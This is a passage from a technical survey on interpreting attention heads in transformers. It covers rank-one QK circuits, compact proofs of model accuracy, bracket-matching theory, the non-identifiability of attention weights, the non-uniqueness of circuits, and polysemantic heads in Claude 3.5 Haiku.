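No list of skip-trigrams can do this. The current token is always Q, so each earlier character can only add a fixed amount to the logit of T minus the logit of F. Call these amounts a, b, c and d. The two strings ending in T require a + c > 0 and b + d > 0, so a + b + c + d > 0. The two ending in F require a + d < 0 and b + c < 0, so the same sum must be less than zero. A bigram rule for Q doesn't help, because it shifts all four cases equally.

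Two attention heads can solve the problem. The first could work like this:

| Attended token | Attention score from Q | What the head writes |
|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | nothing |
| B | 20 | nothing |
| C | 0 | raises T |
| D | 0 | raises F |
| Q | −20 | nothing |

If the string starts with A, the first head attends to C or D and writes the correct answer. If it starts with B, the head attends almost entirely to B and writes almost nothing. The second head handles these strings. It attends to A when A is present and otherwise raises F for C and T for D.

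A search of the tables for strong skip-trigrams would miss B in the first head because its OV entries are all zero, yet B determines whether the head writes anything. When the input is program code, a language model could similarly switch off rules suited to news articles by attending to a programming keyword that contributes nothing.

Olah replied that this is competition between skip-trigrams. He explained that the QK table shows how strongly each token attracts attention, and a token that attracts it strongly can block a weaker one. He added that he had not realised this could produce behaviour like the example's. He is right that the tables still contain everything needed to compute the pattern. Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues point out in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?* (2025) that the normalising sum cancels when one attention weight is divided by another.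 So in a one-layer model, the ratio between the attention that Q gives to B and to C does not depend on what else is in the text.

But Shlegeris is right that the entries can't be understood one at a time. B's effect depends on which other tokens appear with it, so the reader needs to know something about the data as well as the weights.

### A head that finds the largest number

On a simpler task, researchers have replaced the tables with a short rule. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 models from different random seeds to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one layer, one head and no MLP. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

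#### The attention rule

The QK table for this task has 64 rows and 64 columns. Gross and colleagues analysed it with a singular value decomposition, which splits a table into a sum of simpler ones. Each simpler table comes from multiplying one list of numbers by another, and a singular value measures its strength. Across the 151 models, the strongest part had an average singular value of about 7,800, while the next had only 13. The table is therefore almost rank one, meaning that a single part reproduces nearly all of it:

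score from *q* to *k* ≈ σ · u(q) · v(k)

Here *q* is the number in the last position, where the model gives its answer, *k* is the number it attends to, and σ is the singular value. The value of u(q) is nearly the same for all 64 numbers, so it hardly matters which number comes last. The value of v(k) rises steadily with *k*, so larger numbers get more attention.

On average, the attention score rises by 1.236 when *k* increases by one. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each number gets about exp(1.236) ≈ 3.44 times as much attention as a number one smaller. For the sequence 9, 12, 10, 11, the weights are about 0.02, 0.71, 0.06 and 0.21. If the largest number is much larger than the others, it gets almost all the attention.

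The OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to. In the OV table, each number above about 7 raises its own logit more than any other logit. Copying is less reliable for the smallest numbers, but this matters only when all four numbers in the sequence are that small, which happens in about 0.01 percent of cases.

The two circuits together explain why a ratio of 3.44 is enough. The hardest sequences contain the largest number once and the number just below it three times. The three copies together get 3 units of attention for every 3.44 that go to the largest number. If the head copies both numbers equally strongly, the model still outputs the largest, but it would not with a ratio below 3.

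Position plays almost no part. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy changed only from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

#### Proofs as a test of understanding

Gross and colleagues also used the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each model. They computed this minimum from the model's weights and measured the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the computation takes. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a high minimum accuracy, because it removes the need to check every case.

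They tried 102 proof strategies, including these four:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 0.9992 | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 0.953 | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 0.702 | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic with a simplified QK table | 4 million | 0.675 | 4,000 |

The last column shows how many numbers one would still need to fully describe the model's behaviour after accepting the proof's assumptions. For brute force, this is 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million sequences.

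The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence, so its bound is exact but requires no understanding of how the model works. The cubic proof splits the model into its QK circuit, its OV circuit and the direct path from the last token to the logits. It then only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For a sequence with more different numbers, the model must be right if it is right on all the simpler sequences that can be made from it while keeping its largest and last numbers.

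The sub-cubic proofs also use the rule that larger numbers get more attention. They treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the head copies whichever of them would do the most harm. This is a kind of ablation that uses the worst possible replacement instead of zero or an average.

The model is about 99.9 percent accurate, but the guarantee is only 0.702 because the shorter proof cannot rule out some errors that the model doesn't make. Some of this gap reflects the quality of the algebra. Without one technique for bounding sums more tightly, the guarantee falls from 0.702 to 0.349, even though the number of unexplained dimensions stays about the same. The bounds therefore depend on both how good the explanation is and how well someone has turned it into a proof.

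Comparing models gives more direct evidence that the bounds track faithfulness. Some proofs replace the QK table with its strongest rank-one part. At the same length, these proofs tended to give higher guarantees for models whose tables were closer to rank one. In one group of proofs, closeness to rank one accounted for 41 percent of the variation.

#### Structureless errors

Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proofs further but failed. The QK table is a product of four matrices: the embedding twice, W_Q and W_K. Its rank-one approximation has only a small error. But when they approximated each of the four matrices separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

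A rough calculation shows how this happens. The vectors in these models have 32 entries. If you add 32 errors of size 1 with random signs, the total is typically about 6, but in the worst case it is 32. Multiplying four matrices takes three rounds of such sums, so the worst case can be about 180 times the typical one.

Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors because they know of no pattern that explains why the errors mostly cancel. They suspect that in many networks no short explanation exists. Ablation can show that these errors barely affect the output, but a proof still has to account for them.

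Gross and colleagues also could not find a shorter proof for the OV circuit. Its table clearly shows copying, but they could not explain well enough how the weights pass information about 64 numbers through only 32 dimensions, so they still had to multiply out the whole table.

The method has not yet produced useful guarantees for a whole language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. That would avoid writing a new proof by hand for each model and task. The paper obtains a meaningful bound for individual MLP layers, but the errors are too large for one on the full model, even for a small model that writes children's stories.

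### Two heads that identify the right name

Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model has to pick the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small does this with a chain of heads across several layers. Adhikari trained much smaller models on a version stripped of everything but the names:

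- John Mary Mary → John
- John Mary John → Mary

One marker comes before the first name and another after the third, where the model gives its answer. With six possible names, there are only 60 sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. A perfect score therefore means the model is right on every possible input, but it doesn't show whether the model could handle inputs it hadn't seen in training.

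A single-layer model with one head failed. It attended about equally to the first two names and gave each a probability of about 50 percent. With two heads, the model was right every time. Adhikari compared the vector that each head writes with the embeddings of the correct and incorrect names:

first head ≈ correct + incorrect

second head ≈ correct − incorrect

Adding the two cancels the incorrect name and strengthens the correct one. The match isn't exact, because the second head's output also points partly in the direction of the sum.

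Skip-trigrams can solve this task if they use position. Rules that raise the score of any name in the first two positions and lower the score of the name in the third always give the right answer, and two heads with fixed attention to those positions could implement them. Adhikari argues that the model must go beyond skip-trigrams because they cannot solve the task, but that is true only of skip-trigrams that ignore position. The result therefore doesn't show that a model needs competition between tokens to do this task. Adhikari also trained a version without position information, and it reached only about 70 percent accuracy.

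The second head's attention pattern is harder to interpret than it looks, because the ratio of its attention between the first two names can't depend on the third. For John and Mary, in that order, the ratio must be the same whether the third name is John or Mary. This conflicts with Adhikari's description of the head as attending to the third name and to whichever of the first two differs from it, which would pick out the correct answer through attention alone.

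An average over many names can still produce the pattern that Adhikari reports. Suppose a head gives Mary 10 times as much attention as John in the same position, and gives any name 5 times as much attention in the third position as in the first or second. The weights are then:

| Sequence | First name | Second name | Third name |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Mary Mary | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Mary John John | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
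| Average | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

In both sequences, the correct answer is the first name. The head simply attends more to Mary than to John, but its average attention is higher on the first name than on the second, so it seems to favor the correct answer. In sequences where the third name repeats the first, the averages for the first two positions swap, so the head again seems to favor the correct answer. The head Adhikari studied may work this way, or it may favor some of the six names over others in a more complicated way. Either way, the averaged heat map doesn't show what the head does on any one input.

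### Sixteen heads that count

Zsámboki and colleagues asked whether heads in the same layer divide a task between them or all do the same thing. Their model reads a string of 0s, 1s and 2s followed by an equals sign. It must output 4 if there are more 1s than 0s and 5 otherwise, followed by an end-of-sequence marker. The 2s are a distraction. The main model had one layer, 16 heads and no information about position.

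Zsámboki and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each head's output alone to find out what the head had learned. The classifier's accuracy was above 98 percent for about half of the heads, close to chance for about 40 percent, and in between for a few.

Two attention ratios explain most of the difference. Successful heads attend about equally to each 0 and each 1, and at least ten times less to each 2. With n₀ zeros and n₁ ones, such a head computes approximately:

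output ≈ (n₀v₀ + n₁v₁) / (n₀ + n₁)

A successful head's output is a point on the line between the value vectors v₀ and v₁, closer to v₁ when there are more 1s. Some failed heads attend almost entirely to 0s, so their output stays near v₀ whatever the counts are. Others attend too much to the 2s, which adds noise. These failed patterns are just as easy to describe as the successful ones, but they don't help with counting.

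Zsámboki and colleagues confirmed that the attention pattern matters most by removing all attention to 2s and varying the ratio of attention on 0s to attention on 1s, while leaving the value vectors unchanged. Nearly every head then separated the two answers almost perfectly when the ratio was between 0.1 and 10.

Many of the heads therefore solve the whole counting problem in parallel, rather than each doing part of it. But when the researchers kept only one head and used the model's own output layer, accuracy was 50 percent for all but one of the heads. The model needed all 16 heads for a perfect score.

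This is because the output layer also has to predict the end marker after the answer. The output layer gives most heads a strong bias towards either 4 or 5, and these biases balance only when the heads are combined. Someone who tested one head at a time with the output layer would have concluded that nearly all were useless, even though about half contained almost the whole answer.

In principle, the model also didn't need 16 heads, because Zsámboki and colleagues constructed a solution with a single head and vectors of length one. But when they trained models of that size from 650 random starts, none learned to separate the answers perfectly. Training may not find the simplest solution that a person can write down.

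### Why larger models are harder

A head's behaviour can be hard to summarise even in a single-layer model. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied had the same basic design as the ones trained to count or find the largest number, but they learned from ordinary text with a much larger vocabulary, and no short rule for each head emerged. Researchers found short rules in models trained on tasks they had chosen themselves, with vocabularies of 8 or 64 tokens, where they knew what the model was supposed to compute and could often check every input. Even under these conditions a reading can be wrong, since researchers at first misunderstood a two-head model they had designed to learn a few skip-trigrams.

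In all of these models, each row of the QK table has an obvious label, such as "keep" or 57. Heads in later layers also respond to features that earlier layers have written, and researchers have to identify those features before they can state a rule about them. None of the single-layer models above has an MLP, although the single-layer models that researchers have trained on modular addition do. MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

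No head in a one-layer model can use another head's output to decide where to attend. This rules out induction heads and limits what the model can compute. Suppose a text lists everyone's mother and everyone's employer, and the question is where Mary's mother works. The natural method is to find the mother's name, then use it to look up her employer. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) proves that one-layer softmax transformers below a certain size cannot solve this kind of problem, called function composition, even with unlimited numerical precision. Models with more layers can solve it by combining heads across layers, but the attention patterns in their later layers depend on computations that these single-layer models don't perform.

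## Whether a task fixes the attention pattern

Researchers often look for a head that does what a person would do. This worked in the models that find the largest of four numbers, because the head attended most to the largest number and copied it. If every model that solves a task had to work in the expected way, researchers would know from the task which pattern to look for. Bracket matching is a good test of whether models have to work that way, because the obvious method is easy to state and researchers can check every step.

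### The expected pattern for matching brackets

A Dyck language is the set of all balanced strings made from some number of bracket types. With round and curly brackets, "( { } )" is in the language and "( { ) }" is not. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, and researchers usually set a maximum depth.

The model reads the start of a string and predicts what can come next. A new bracket of any type can open as long as the depth is below the maximum. But only one type of closing bracket can follow, the one that matches the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Programmers track this with a stack, a list where items go on and come off at the same end, so this bracket is called the top of the stack. For the string "( { } )", the steps are:

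| Token just read | Depth | Brackets still open | Top of the stack | Closing bracket that can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | ( | ( | ) |
| { | 2 | ( { | { | } |
| ( | 3 | ( { ( | ( | ) |
| ) | 2 | ( { | { | } |
| } | 1 | ( | ( | ) |
| ) | 0 | none | none | none |

The obvious pattern is for an attention head to attend from each token to the top of the stack. After the fourth token, for example, the head would skip the closed pair "( )" and attend to "{". Ebrahimi and colleagues proposed this pattern, and Wen, Li and colleagues later asked whether a transformer needs it in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023).

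### Why uniform attention is enough

Wen and colleagues analyse two-layer transformers, assuming that the first layer gives each token a vector that depends only on its bracket type and depth. The second layer must then determine which bracket type to close.

It can do this while attending equally to every token. Suppose each opening bracket has a value vector that stands for its type and depth, and the closing bracket that matches it has exactly the opposite vector. After "( {", the average of the four values is:

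(round₁ + curly₂ + round₃ − round₃) / 4 = (round₁ + curly₂) / 4

The closed pair has cancelled, leaving only the brackets that are still open. The last token's own vector records that the depth is now 2, so the MLP after the attention layer can look up the type at depth 2 and predict "}". The model would match brackets perfectly even though the heat map would show equal attention to every token.

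Cancellation is also necessary for the model to handle strings of any length. The only closing bracket that can follow "(" is ")", and this remains true after "( { }", "( { } { }" and so on. Suppose "(" contributes a vector of length 1 to the weighted sum and each "{ }" leaves a remainder of length 0.01. After 1,000 such pairs, the remainders have a combined length of 10, which is ten times the contribution of the unclosed "(".

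Let *q* be the closing bracket from which the head attends, *o* an earlier opening bracket and *c* the closing bracket that matches *o*. The pair cancels when

exp(s(q, o)) · v(o) + exp(s(q, c)) · v(c) = 0

where s is the attention score and v the value vector. The softmax divides both terms by the same sum, so it drops out. The values don't depend on *q*, so the two terms can cancel for every *q* only if the difference s(q, o) − s(q, c) is always the same. For any two attending closing brackets *q* and *q′*, this gives the balance condition:

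(x_q − x_q′)ᵀ W_QᵀW_K (x_o − x_c) = 0

Here x is the vector that the second layer receives for each token. Wen and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary for optimal predictions. They also prove that it is sufficient, in the sense that whenever it holds, some choice of the remaining weights makes the model's predictions optimal. Uniform attention satisfies the condition, because setting W_Q to zero makes every score zero, and many other patterns satisfy it too.

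A second theorem covers strings of limited length, where balance only has to be approximate. If no string has more than ten closed pairs, remainders of 0.01 per pair add up to at most 0.1, which has little effect. This allows an even wider range of attention patterns.

The stack-like pattern needs more information than this first layer provides. In "( ) ( { }", both round opening brackets have the same type and depth, so the second layer must give them equal attention, although only the later one is still open. To attend only to the later one, the second layer would also need information about position.

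### Why one weight matrix doesn't identify the function

Reading weight matrices one at a time has the same problem as reading the attention pattern. A third theorem in the same paper shows that deleting some weights from a large transformer with random weights can, with high probability, produce a close approximation of any given smaller transformer. The same random network can therefore become a bracket matcher or something quite different, depending on which weights one deletes.

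The entries left in each matrix are still random numbers. They determine a function only in combination with the other matrices, so no single matrix identifies what the network computes. The theorem shows that such networks can exist. Ordinary training doesn't build models by deleting random weights, so the theorem doesn't show that trained matrices are equally uninformative.

### What trained models learn

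Training might still favour the stack-like pattern even though the task doesn't require it. To find out, Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer from 40 random starts, reaching at least 97 percent accuracy. They then compared the second-layer attention patterns across runs:

variation(A, A′) = Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − A′ᵢⱼ)²

This is zero for identical patterns, and each row can add at most 2.

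| Patterns compared | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Trained models with a linear position encoding | 2.20 |
| Trained models without position encoding | 2.27 |
| Random patterns | 2.85 |
| Trained models with the constrained first layer | 0.24 |

The unconstrained models' attention patterns differed from one another almost as much as random patterns do, and typical ones did not match the stack-like pattern. When the first layer could pass on only type and depth, patterns from different runs agreed much more closely. But this agreement is not evidence of the expected pattern, which such a first layer cannot support exactly.

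Learned patterns can vary more than random ones, because random rows tend to spread their attention and two spread-out rows can't differ by much. Two rows that each put all their attention on a different token differ by 2, the maximum. Learned patterns did vary more in one of the paper's additional comparisons. On further Dyck prefixes, the average variation was 14.51 and 11.92. These totals can't be compared directly with the table, since longer strings have more rows.

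Wen and colleagues also tested whether balance matters in practice. They added a penalty to the training loss that encourages balance by comparing the model's outputs on strings that differ only in balanced brackets. These models had more balanced attention and did better on strings longer than those in training. This is evidence that the theory describes something real in trained models, although balance is a property of the computation that can't be seen in any single attention pattern.

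### When the stack-like pattern does appear

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) later found a very different result on the same kind of task in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. Their models also had two layers with one head each, but the strings had 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. In the largest base models, the second-layer head put about 98 to 99.7 percent of its attention on the top of the stack, compared with about 1.3 percent under uniform attention. The pattern was stable across random seeds and held on longer and deeper strings than the model had seen in training.

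The models also depended on this pattern. On harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types, blocking attention to the top of the stack lowered accuracy on distant bracket pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking attention to a random token. Sharma and colleagues then used activation patching to find where the model retrieved the answer. Restoring the clean activity just before the second attention layer recovered nothing, while restoring it just after that layer recovered the correct answer every time.

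Neither study isolates the reason for the difference. It may be the learned position encoding that Sharma and colleagues used, which could help the head distinguish open brackets from closed ones of the same type and depth. Limited space in the residual stream may also explain it. The simplest version of the uniform solution uses a separate direction for every combination of type and depth, which would be 200 directions here, but the residual stream had at most 64 dimensions. A head that retrieves a single bracket only has to pass on which of the 20 types it is.

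Sharma and colleagues also trained four models to match a verb to its subject in simple template sentences. All four were more than 99 percent accurate, but only three relied on attention from the verb to the subject. Blocking that attention reduced accuracy to chance in those three but not in the fourth.

Some evidence also comes from models trained on ordinary text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports a circuit for nested brackets in such a model, which it describes as probably the first found outside artificial training data. But the paper leaves open whether transformers generally learn the bracket-matching algorithms that people have written for them.

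Wen and colleagues' argument is compatible with all of this because it targets what they call "myopic" methods, which examine individual components in isolation. They don't deny that training can produce readable patterns or that an analysis of the whole circuit can work. Their own balance condition, for example, is a short rule that explains how a model with uniform attention matches brackets, and finding it requires looking at scores and values together. Under their assumptions, the task requires matched brackets to cancel but doesn't determine where the head attends.

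### When different weights give the same output

The bracket results compare separately trained models. A single head can also give the same output with different attention weights when a text has more tokens than the head's value vectors have entries, as the earlier count of equations showed. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves this and calls such weights not identifiable, because the head's output doesn't determine them uniquely.

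A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a head's values are single numbers, and three tokens have values 1, 2 and 3. Attention weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 2. Adding a multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights doesn't change the output, because 1·1 − 2·2 + 1·3 = 0, and the weights still sum to one because the entries of (1, −2, 1) sum to zero. Adding 0.1 times this vector gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Adding 0.3 times it gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), where the token that had received the most attention receives none. The output is still 2 in both cases.

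Softmax weights are always greater than zero, so at least a small change of this kind is always possible. How large it can be depends on the pattern. If all the attention is on the token with value 1, the output is 1, and no other weights can produce it, because any attention to the other tokens would raise the average. Brunner and colleagues note this exception for heads that attend to a single token, where an alternative exists only if some mixture of other value vectors equals the attended one. Sharp patterns can therefore be much less ambiguous than diffuse ones.

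To compute effective attention, they remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the output:

effective attention = A − (projection of A onto the changes that leave the output the same)

In the example, all three sets of weights have the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These numbers still give an output of 2, but they sum to 0.86, and in other cases some can be negative. The largest number is for the third token, although the head originally gave that token only a fifth of its attention. Effective attention therefore describes what the output depends on, but it is a poor guide to which token the head selected. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction, called efficient attention, that keeps the weights positive and summing to one.

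Brunner and colleagues compared effective and ordinary attention in BERT, whose value vectors have 64 entries. The two were identical on Wikipedia passages with fewer than 64 tokens. On longer passages, up to 128 tokens, the correlation between them fell as length increased. The large peak of attention on separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention, which fits the finding by Kobayashi and colleagues that these tokens contribute little.

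The proof establishes which weights would produce the same output from the given value vectors, but not whether the head could produce those weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the length of the key vectors matters too. Keys with 64 entries limit which rows of scores any query can produce, so the head may be unable to produce many of the alternative weights. The original result shows that one can't recover the weights from the output alone. A researcher who has the model can compute them directly, but deciding how much they explain is harder.

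### Whether a circuit explanation is unique

Like a single attention pattern, a circuit (a set of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour) may not settle how a model works, because several circuits may reproduce the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether circuits are unique in networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation.

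Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subset of the network as if it were a complete network, and 85 of these subsets, or circuits, computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activity.

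They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that implement it. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and these two algorithms have different intermediate steps. They tested both by changing the neurons assigned to each step and checking whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. They found 159 assignments that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

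Some of these explanations may differ only in a connection that hardly matters, so the raw counts probably overstate the disagreement. It is more troubling that two different algorithms both passed an interventional test. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

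Méloux and colleagues caution that these networks are very different from language models. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the purpose is to predict or control a model, several explanations may serve equally well. Uniqueness matters more when someone claims to have found the algorithm the model uses.

Such claims always depend on assumptions about how a network stores information. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable conditions, arbitrarily complicated mappings can match any neural network to any algorithm. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, but the explanation then depends on the assumption that the model represents its features linearly.

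Interventions on components also rely on assumptions. *Position* (2026) calls on researchers to state these openly and lists three for activation patching: the patched components account for every causal path, patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the chosen measure captures the property of interest. The method of removing a component can also change the conclusion. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activity with activity from other inputs.

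### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Language models may also have many valid circuits for one behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. If the model scores the correct answer far enough above the alternatives, the small difference in output doesn't change its prediction. The proof shows that such circuits exist, but not how often researchers would find them.

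In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" they should predict D. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They ran an automated circuit search three times for each condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

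The circuits were less specialised than they looked. Those for different frequency bands contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But the connections found for one band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between bands also had little effect on the computation. Repeated searches in the same band found different connections too, so much of the variety came from the search. Where several connections could do the same job, the algorithm had to keep some and discard others, and small differences could determine which ones it kept.

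The tests could detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same procedure found circuits in them that differed in both structure and function.

When testing a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections. They recommend the stricter test, and suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

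These results make non-uniqueness less alarming than it seemed from the XOR counts, because circuits that look different may describe the same computation. But the circuits consist of connections between whole components, and the study didn't test for specialisation by token position, so the results don't show whether a head follows the same attention rule for rare tokens as for common ones.

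## Why some heads resist reading

Reading a head assumes that the head is the right unit to read. But a designer fixes the number of heads before training, and nothing forces each head to learn exactly one behaviour that fits in a sentence. Luger and colleagues separate three reasons why a head may not have such a description:

- The head is polysemantic, meaning that it carries out several unrelated behaviours.
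- The behaviour is in attention superposition, meaning that several heads share it while also serving other behaviours.
- The behaviour has high rank, meaning that it takes many dimensions to describe even if one head carries it out alone.

These causes can occur together, but they need different remedies. A researcher can split a polysemantic head into parts, or combine the parts of several heads that share a behaviour. Neither helps with high rank, because the correct unit of analysis is itself complicated.

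### What rank means

A head has a rank-one QK circuit if its attention score is a single product:

score from *i* to *j* = (a · xᵢ)(b · xⱼ)

A head with a rank-one query-key circuit computes its attention score by multiplying the attending token's component along one direction, a, by the attended token's component along another, b. The head that finds the largest of four numbers is close to rank one. A circuit of rank *r* sums *r* such products, and a head whose queries and keys have 128 entries can sum as many as 128.

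A high-rank head can still be easy to read. To perform induction, a head has to pair "the current token is X" with "the previous token was X" for many different tokens X, which takes many products, but one sentence can describe them all. A head is hard to read when nobody can say what its products have in common.

The OV circuit also has a rank, the number of independent directions the head can write. A single skip-trigram such as "keep … in → mind" needs only one direction, while copying arbitrary tokens needs many.

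### Why heads differ from neurons

An MLP neuron always writes along the same direction. If its activation is 2 on both a year and a Korean word, it adds the same vector to the residual stream in both cases. Later layers can distinguish the two only if other neurons respond differently to them, and then the meaning lies in a combination of neurons. A polysemantic neuron therefore normally implies superposition.

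A head can write in many directions. Suppose a head writes (1, 0, 0) when it links the parts of a year and (0, 1, 0) when it links the parts of a word. A later component that reads only the first entry will respond only to years and needs no information from any other head. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic with or without superposition.

The rule for neurons has some exceptions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a one-layer model whose training encouraged sparse activations. One of its neurons responded to three unrelated kinds of text, including "it's" and "many of", and no other neuron distinguished them. The output layer distinguished them by combining the neuron's activation with the rest of the residual stream. In a variant where the output layer received only the MLP's output, a neuron was weakly active for personal pronouns and strongly active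 for the "m" in "diplomacy", so the strength of its activation distinguished the two.

### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Luger and colleagues used their HeadVis viewer to study four heads that range from easy to read to only partly understood.

#### Fuzzy induction

The first head performs induction on rhymes. In one passage of verse, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. QK attribution traces this to an interaction between a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. OV attribution shows that the head copies the line break, just as an ordinary induction head copies whatever it attends to.

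Other heads in the model match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. The usual rule for induction covers all of these heads once a researcher describes the match in terms of features rather than tokens.

#### A head with three behaviours

The second head, in an early layer, is known for measuring the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and of years from 1000 to 1999, which the model's tokenizer splits into two tokens. In 1776, for example, the head attends from "776" to "1".

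Luger and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it writes most strongly. The three behaviours formed distinct clusters in all three projections, and few of the examples they browsed showed any other behaviour. They are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. They have not determined whether it shares any of these behaviours with other heads, and they have not run the most direct test, building three separate heads that together reproduce this one.

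The head's cut-off at 1986 is still unexplained, because the tokenizer treats all years up to 1999 alike and nothing in the attributions suggested a difference between those years.

#### Answer selection

The third head, from the middle of the model, is known for answering multiple-choice questions. The clustering that worked for the previous head fails here because the queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud.

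Luger and colleagues looked instead at attributions for a multiple-choice question, a piece of code that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head copied content from the attended token. It attended to that token because a feature there for "the model has marked this as relevant" matched a feature at the attending token for "about to produce the relevant content". But each example involved different features, and the multiple-choice feature at the attending token was never active together with the sentiment feature at the attended token.

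To test whether these were really separate behaviours, the researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and searched for other features that pointed in a similar direction after the same multiplication. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in a wider range of contexts. These features are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, so their similarity comes from the head's weights. For the head that links the parts of years, the same test found only features about years.

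Their best guess is that this head has one high-rank behaviour, which helps the model repeat something from the context by identifying what the model is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and "relevant content" is too vague to test. A precise description would let them check every example in the dataset for exceptions.

#### Same-set suppression

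The fourth head attends between places, people and teams, but it often pairs the wrong ones. It attends from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. When the researchers wrote their own sentences, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

A further test used 185 generated sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", with one foreign city among the five. In 98 percent of them, the country name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If attention were unrelated to which cities belonged to the country, this would happen in about 20 percent.

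The head's weights explain this result. Luger and colleagues computed a query vector for each country and a key vector for each city, and subtracted the average query and the average key. They then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones:

| Vectors compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
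| Country's query and other cities' keys | +0.01 |
| Country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |

A country and its cities start out slightly similar, but W_Q and W_K reverse the sign of that similarity. A country's own cities then get lower attention scores than foreign ones, so the softmax gives foreign cities more weight.

This rule fits controlled sentences much better than ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples don't involve places at all, and others involve only places from the same region. In the case mentioned earlier, from a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The information about Zambia at that word came from the name of a Zambian charity.

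When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, it was 0.10. The median across the 51 other African countries was 0.27. This fits the suppression rule, but the rule alone doesn't explain why attention was three times as high for Ivory Coast as for a typical foreign country. The roles are also reversed from the test sentences, where the country attends to the item that doesn't belong. Here the country itself doesn't belong, and it attends to something that does. Luger and colleagues think both are cases of a broader behaviour that they cannot yet describe, so it is unclear whether this head has one complicated behaviour or several.

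### Looking for better units

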